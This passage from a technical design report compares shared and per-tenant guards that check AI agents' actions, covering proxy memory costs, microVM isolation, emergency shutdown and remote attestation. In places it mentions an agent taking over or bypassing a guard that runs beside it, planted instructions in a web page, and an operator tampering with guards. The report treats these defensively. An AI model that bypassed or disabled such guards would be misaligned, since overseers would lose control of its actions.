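Access rules also have to reach each guard without leaving a period when requests go unchecked. *Meshlib* (Mostafaei and Van Liempd, 2026) solves this for ordinary network services. A central component sends each service its access rules, and a library inside the service checks incoming requests. A shared proxy checks them until the library confirms that it has installed the current version of the rules, and takes over again if the library shuts down. The library refuses requests from senders it can't identify.

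When a service checks requests with a library inside its own program, the library protects the service, so the service's owner has every reason to keep it. This differs from guarding an agent with a library, which is a mistake because the agent's owner can remove it. Istio is a service mesh, a layer of proxies that encrypts and controls traffic between programs. Its *Security Model* applies similar reasoning to sidecars, which are proxies that run beside each program. It tells operators to assume that whoever compromises a program also controls its sidecar. The intruder can then bypass the rules in that sidecar, but not the rules that protect other programs.

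Acme should therefore use its own guard to check whatever arrives from Bolt, rather than rely on a check that runs beside Bolt's agent. To restrain its own agent, Acme needs a guard that the agent can't take over, so the guard must at least run in a separate account or container.

Istio's newer ambient mode falls between one guard per tenant and one for everybody. The programs on each machine share one proxy, the ztunnel, which holds their credentials. According to Istio's *Ambient Mesh Security Deep Dive*, the ztunnel receives a program's credential only while that program is running on the machine, so an attacker who takes over the ztunnel gets only the credentials of programs running there. An operator could run Acme and Bolt on separate machines and still manage both in the same way.

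Podala Narasimha's Kubernetes design has one gateway that all agents share, but keeps the credentials in separate tool servers behind it. Agents can reach only the gateway, the model and the service that looks up addresses. Kubernetes also checks every change under its own rules, even if an agent bypasses the gateway with a stolen token. Someone who broke into the gateway wouldn't automatically get every login, but they could read the calls that pass through it and send their own. Podala Narasimha counts the gateway among the parts that everyone must trust. He designed the system for agents that run a company's own infrastructure, so Acme and Bolt would also each need their own tool servers.

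### What fifty guards cost

Direct comparisons of shared and separate guards for AI agents are rare, but comparisons of service mesh proxies are a reasonable substitute, because these proxies also check requests and can be shared or separate.

Istio's *Performance and Scalability* gives figures for version 1.24 when each proxy handles 1,000 small requests a second. A sidecar uses about 60 MB of memory and 0.20 of a processor core, while a ztunnel uses 12 MB and 0.06 of a core. The ztunnel uses less partly because it has fewer functions. As Istio explains elsewhere, it encrypts traffic and checks identities, but rules about the content of web requests need an additional waypoint proxy. A waypoint uses another 60 MB and 0.25 of a core.

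A guard must read content to tell an offer of €42 from one of €50, so the fair comparison is between a sidecar for every tenant and one ztunnel with one waypoint.

Bremler Barr, Lavi and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report*, measured higher overhead in an independent test. With 3,200 requests a second between two programs on one machine, Istio's sidecars added 255 MiB of memory on the sender's side and 169 MiB on the receiver's, while ambient mode added 26 MiB on each. Linkerd, another mesh with one proxy per program, added 62 and 63 MiB. Much of the overhead therefore comes from the proxy's implementation rather than from giving each tenant its own.

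For 50 tenants, these figures give:

| Arrangement | Calculation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| One ztunnel and one waypoint for everybody, by Istio's figures | 12 + 60 MB | 72 MB |
| A sidecar for each tenant, by Istio's figures | 50 × 60 MB | 3,000 MB |
| One ztunnel and a waypoint for each tenant, by Istio's figures | 12 + 50 × 60 MB | 3,012 MB |
| A Linkerd proxy for each tenant, sender's side, from Bremler Barr and colleagues | 50 × 62 MiB | 3,100 MiB |
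| An Istio sidecar for each tenant, sender's side, from Bremler Barr and colleagues | 50 × 255 MiB | 12,750 MiB |
| An OpenClaw cell for each tenant, if every cell reaches its default limit | 50 × 2 GB | 100 GB |

Separate proxies would take roughly 3 to 13 GB, which fits on one ordinary server. The 72 MB figure for a shared proxy is too low for 50 real tenants, because a proxy needs more memory as its configuration grows, and this one would hold every tenant's rules. The third line shows that ambient mode saves nothing once each tenant has its own content-checking proxy. The last line gives a maximum rather than a measured value, and a cell contains far more than a guard.

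Fifty sidecars at Istio's test load would use 10 processor cores to handle 50,000 requests a second. Agents that wait for a language model between steps make far fewer calls, so processor time would hardly matter.

Sidecars add little delay at moderate loads. In tests with bursts of up to 1,000 messages a second, *MANATEE* (2026) found that Istio's sidecars made requests 60% to 75% slower than with no mesh, but the added delay was well below a thousandth of a second. Under the heavier load in Bremler Barr and colleagues' test, 99% of requests finished within 0.22 seconds without a mesh, 0.24 seconds in ambient mode and 0.60 seconds with Istio's sidecars. These times include the 0.2 seconds that the test server waited before each answer.

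Running each guard in a microVM instead of a container takes more resources. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which describes the sandboxes that the AI company DeepSeek uses to train agents, reports stable operation with at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one machine. If guards needed about as many resources as those sandboxes, 50 of them would take up 1.6% of such a machine as containers and 6.3% as microVMs. Both densities are lower bounds, so the real ratio could differ. MicroVMs use more memory partly because a virtual machine with plenty to spare is under little pressure to return any to the host.

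*Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) recovers some of the memory used by running whole agents in microVMs. When a program finishes, the host can be left holding memory that nobody needs, so *Tide* lets the virtual machine report which memory the host can take back. On six tasks with three coding agents, this cut the harness's share of the host's memory, measured over time, by 34% to 45%, and the harness took 1% to 5% longer. A guard that does little except check calls should have fewer peaks in memory use, so it would probably gain less.

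MicroVMs also start more slowly. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which presents a competing product called Edera, measured startup times of about 0.6 seconds for Docker, 0.7 for gVisor, 1.9 for Kata and 2.4 for Firecracker. The delay matters for a sandbox that runs for only one task, but much less for a guard that starts once and runs for weeks.

These figures don't include a language model. If the guard uses one to judge calls, running 50 separate copies could take far more resources than everything counted above. The tenants could instead share one model server behind their separate guards, as long as it keeps a separate cache per tenant. Fixed rules take few resources to run, even in a separate process for each tenant.

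### What separate guards lose

The main loss with separate guards is the view across the whole fleet, which lets one guard notice harm that isn't visible in any single agent. How much is lost depends on how the operator groups the agents. If Acme keeps its purchasing, delivery and accounting agents behind one guard and Bolt has its own, Acme can still trace its own data through all three agents. It loses only its view of what happens inside Bolt, which Bolt would not have wanted to share anyway. Acme would lose much more if each agent had a separate guard.

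*ADR-002* notes another drawback of separate guards, which is that anyone who wants figures for all tenants has to collect them from many Gateways. Warnings also have to be passed around. If a supplier's web page contains planted instructions, a shared guard can start blocking it for everybody after the first attack, while separate guards have to share the warning with each other. They could share only the page's address, without saying whose agent read it or what the agent was doing, but Bolt would still learn that some customer visited the page.

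Fifty guards also mean fifty configurations that can drift apart and fifty copies to update when somebody finds a flaw. Automation helps, but the tool that updates them all becomes a powerful shared component. Maintaining the guards could easily cost an operator more than the extra memory.

Separate guards also make emergencies harder to handle. Podala Narasimha recommends a single, rehearsed action that disables an agent by cancelling its identity, stopping its program and cutting its connections. The operator of a shared platform can do all this to Bolt's agent. If Bolt runs its own guard on its own machine, Acme can only refuse the agent's messages and ask Bolt to stop it.

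### When the parties don't trust the operator

Separate cells on one host don't help a firm that distrusts the host's operator. The operator could run a modified guard that copies every offer while its logs look normal. Workload attestation such as SPIRE's doesn't solve this, because the operator controls the software that does the checking.

Remote attestation moves the check into the processor. Some processors can run a program in protected memory that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, can't read. Acme could use this to check a neutral guard in five steps:

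1. The guard's developers publish its code, and Acme or an expert it trusts reviews the code and computes the hash of the finished program.
2. The operator starts the guard in protected memory, and the processor computes a hash of what it loaded.
3. Acme sends a fresh random number, so that the operator can't replay an old answer.
4. The processor returns a statement with the hash, the random number and the guard's public key, signed with a key that traces back to the chip's maker.
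5. Acme checks the signature and compares the hash with its own. If they match, Acme sends its login and its €50 limit, encrypted so that only this guard can read them.

Bolt can do the same, and neither firm has to take the operator's word for which program is running.

Attestation shows only which code the processor loaded. If that code has an error that lets Bolt read Acme's memory, the hash will still match. Acme therefore gains little from attestation if nobody can review the guard, so Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to analyse still applies. The hash must also cover the rules and settings, or the guard must accept them only from their owners. Otherwise the operator could start the genuine guard with a rule that allows everything.

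Attestation can't guarantee that the guard will keep running, either. The operator still controls the power, the network and the disk, so it can stop the guard an hour before a deadline, delay only Acme's messages, or restart the guard with an old copy of its stored data so that an offer Acme has withdrawn still appears open. The guard can detect old data by comparing it with a counter or record outside the operator's control, but it can't prevent the operator from switching it off.

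The firms also have to trust the chip's maker and the protected memory. An operator who can watch the machine closely may still learn something from timing and patterns of memory use.

Giving each party its own guard need not slow the system much. *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026) describes Fasco, which runs each container in a protected area on ARM processors. In a test with 4 KB files, Fasco served 792 requests a second, close to the rate of the ordinary container software used for comparison.

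For most of their dealings, it is simpler for Acme and Bolt to each run their own guard on their own machine and exchange signed offers. Each guard protects its owner, and neither firm has to know what the other's guard does. They need an attested neutral guard only for a step that uses both firms' secrets, such as checking whether Acme's limit is above Bolt's cost without revealing either figure to the other firm.

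### Choosing an arrangement

The choice depends on how the parties relate to each other and to the operator, how much harm a leak would do, and how much data they have to exchange. When a case falls between two rows, the more separate arrangement is usually safer, because an operator can merge two guards later but can't take back a leaked secret.

| Relation between the parties | Harm from a leak | Need to exchange data | Suitable arrangement |
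|---|---|---|---|
| One person, or a team whose members may see each other's work | Low | Constant | One shared guard with one log |
| One firm whose agents differ in what they may see, such as a web reader and a negotiator | Moderate | Frequent | One shared guard outside the agents' reach, with a separate account and login for each agent |
| One firm with an agent that controls large payments or personal records | High | Occasional | A separate guard for that agent, which reports to the firm's common log |
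| Unrelated tenants who trust the operator | Moderate | Little or none | A guard for each tenant in a hardened container, with rules from a common service |
| Unrelated tenants who trust the operator | High | Little or none | A guard for each tenant under gVisor or in a microVM |
| Competitors or trading partners who trust the operator | High | Regular, in a known format | A guard for each party in a microVM, with a small exchange program between them |
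| Parties who don't trust a common operator | High | Regular, in a known format | A guard for each party on its own machine, with signed messages |
| Parties who don't trust a common operator | High | A result that depends on both parties' secrets | The same, plus a small attested program that returns only the result |
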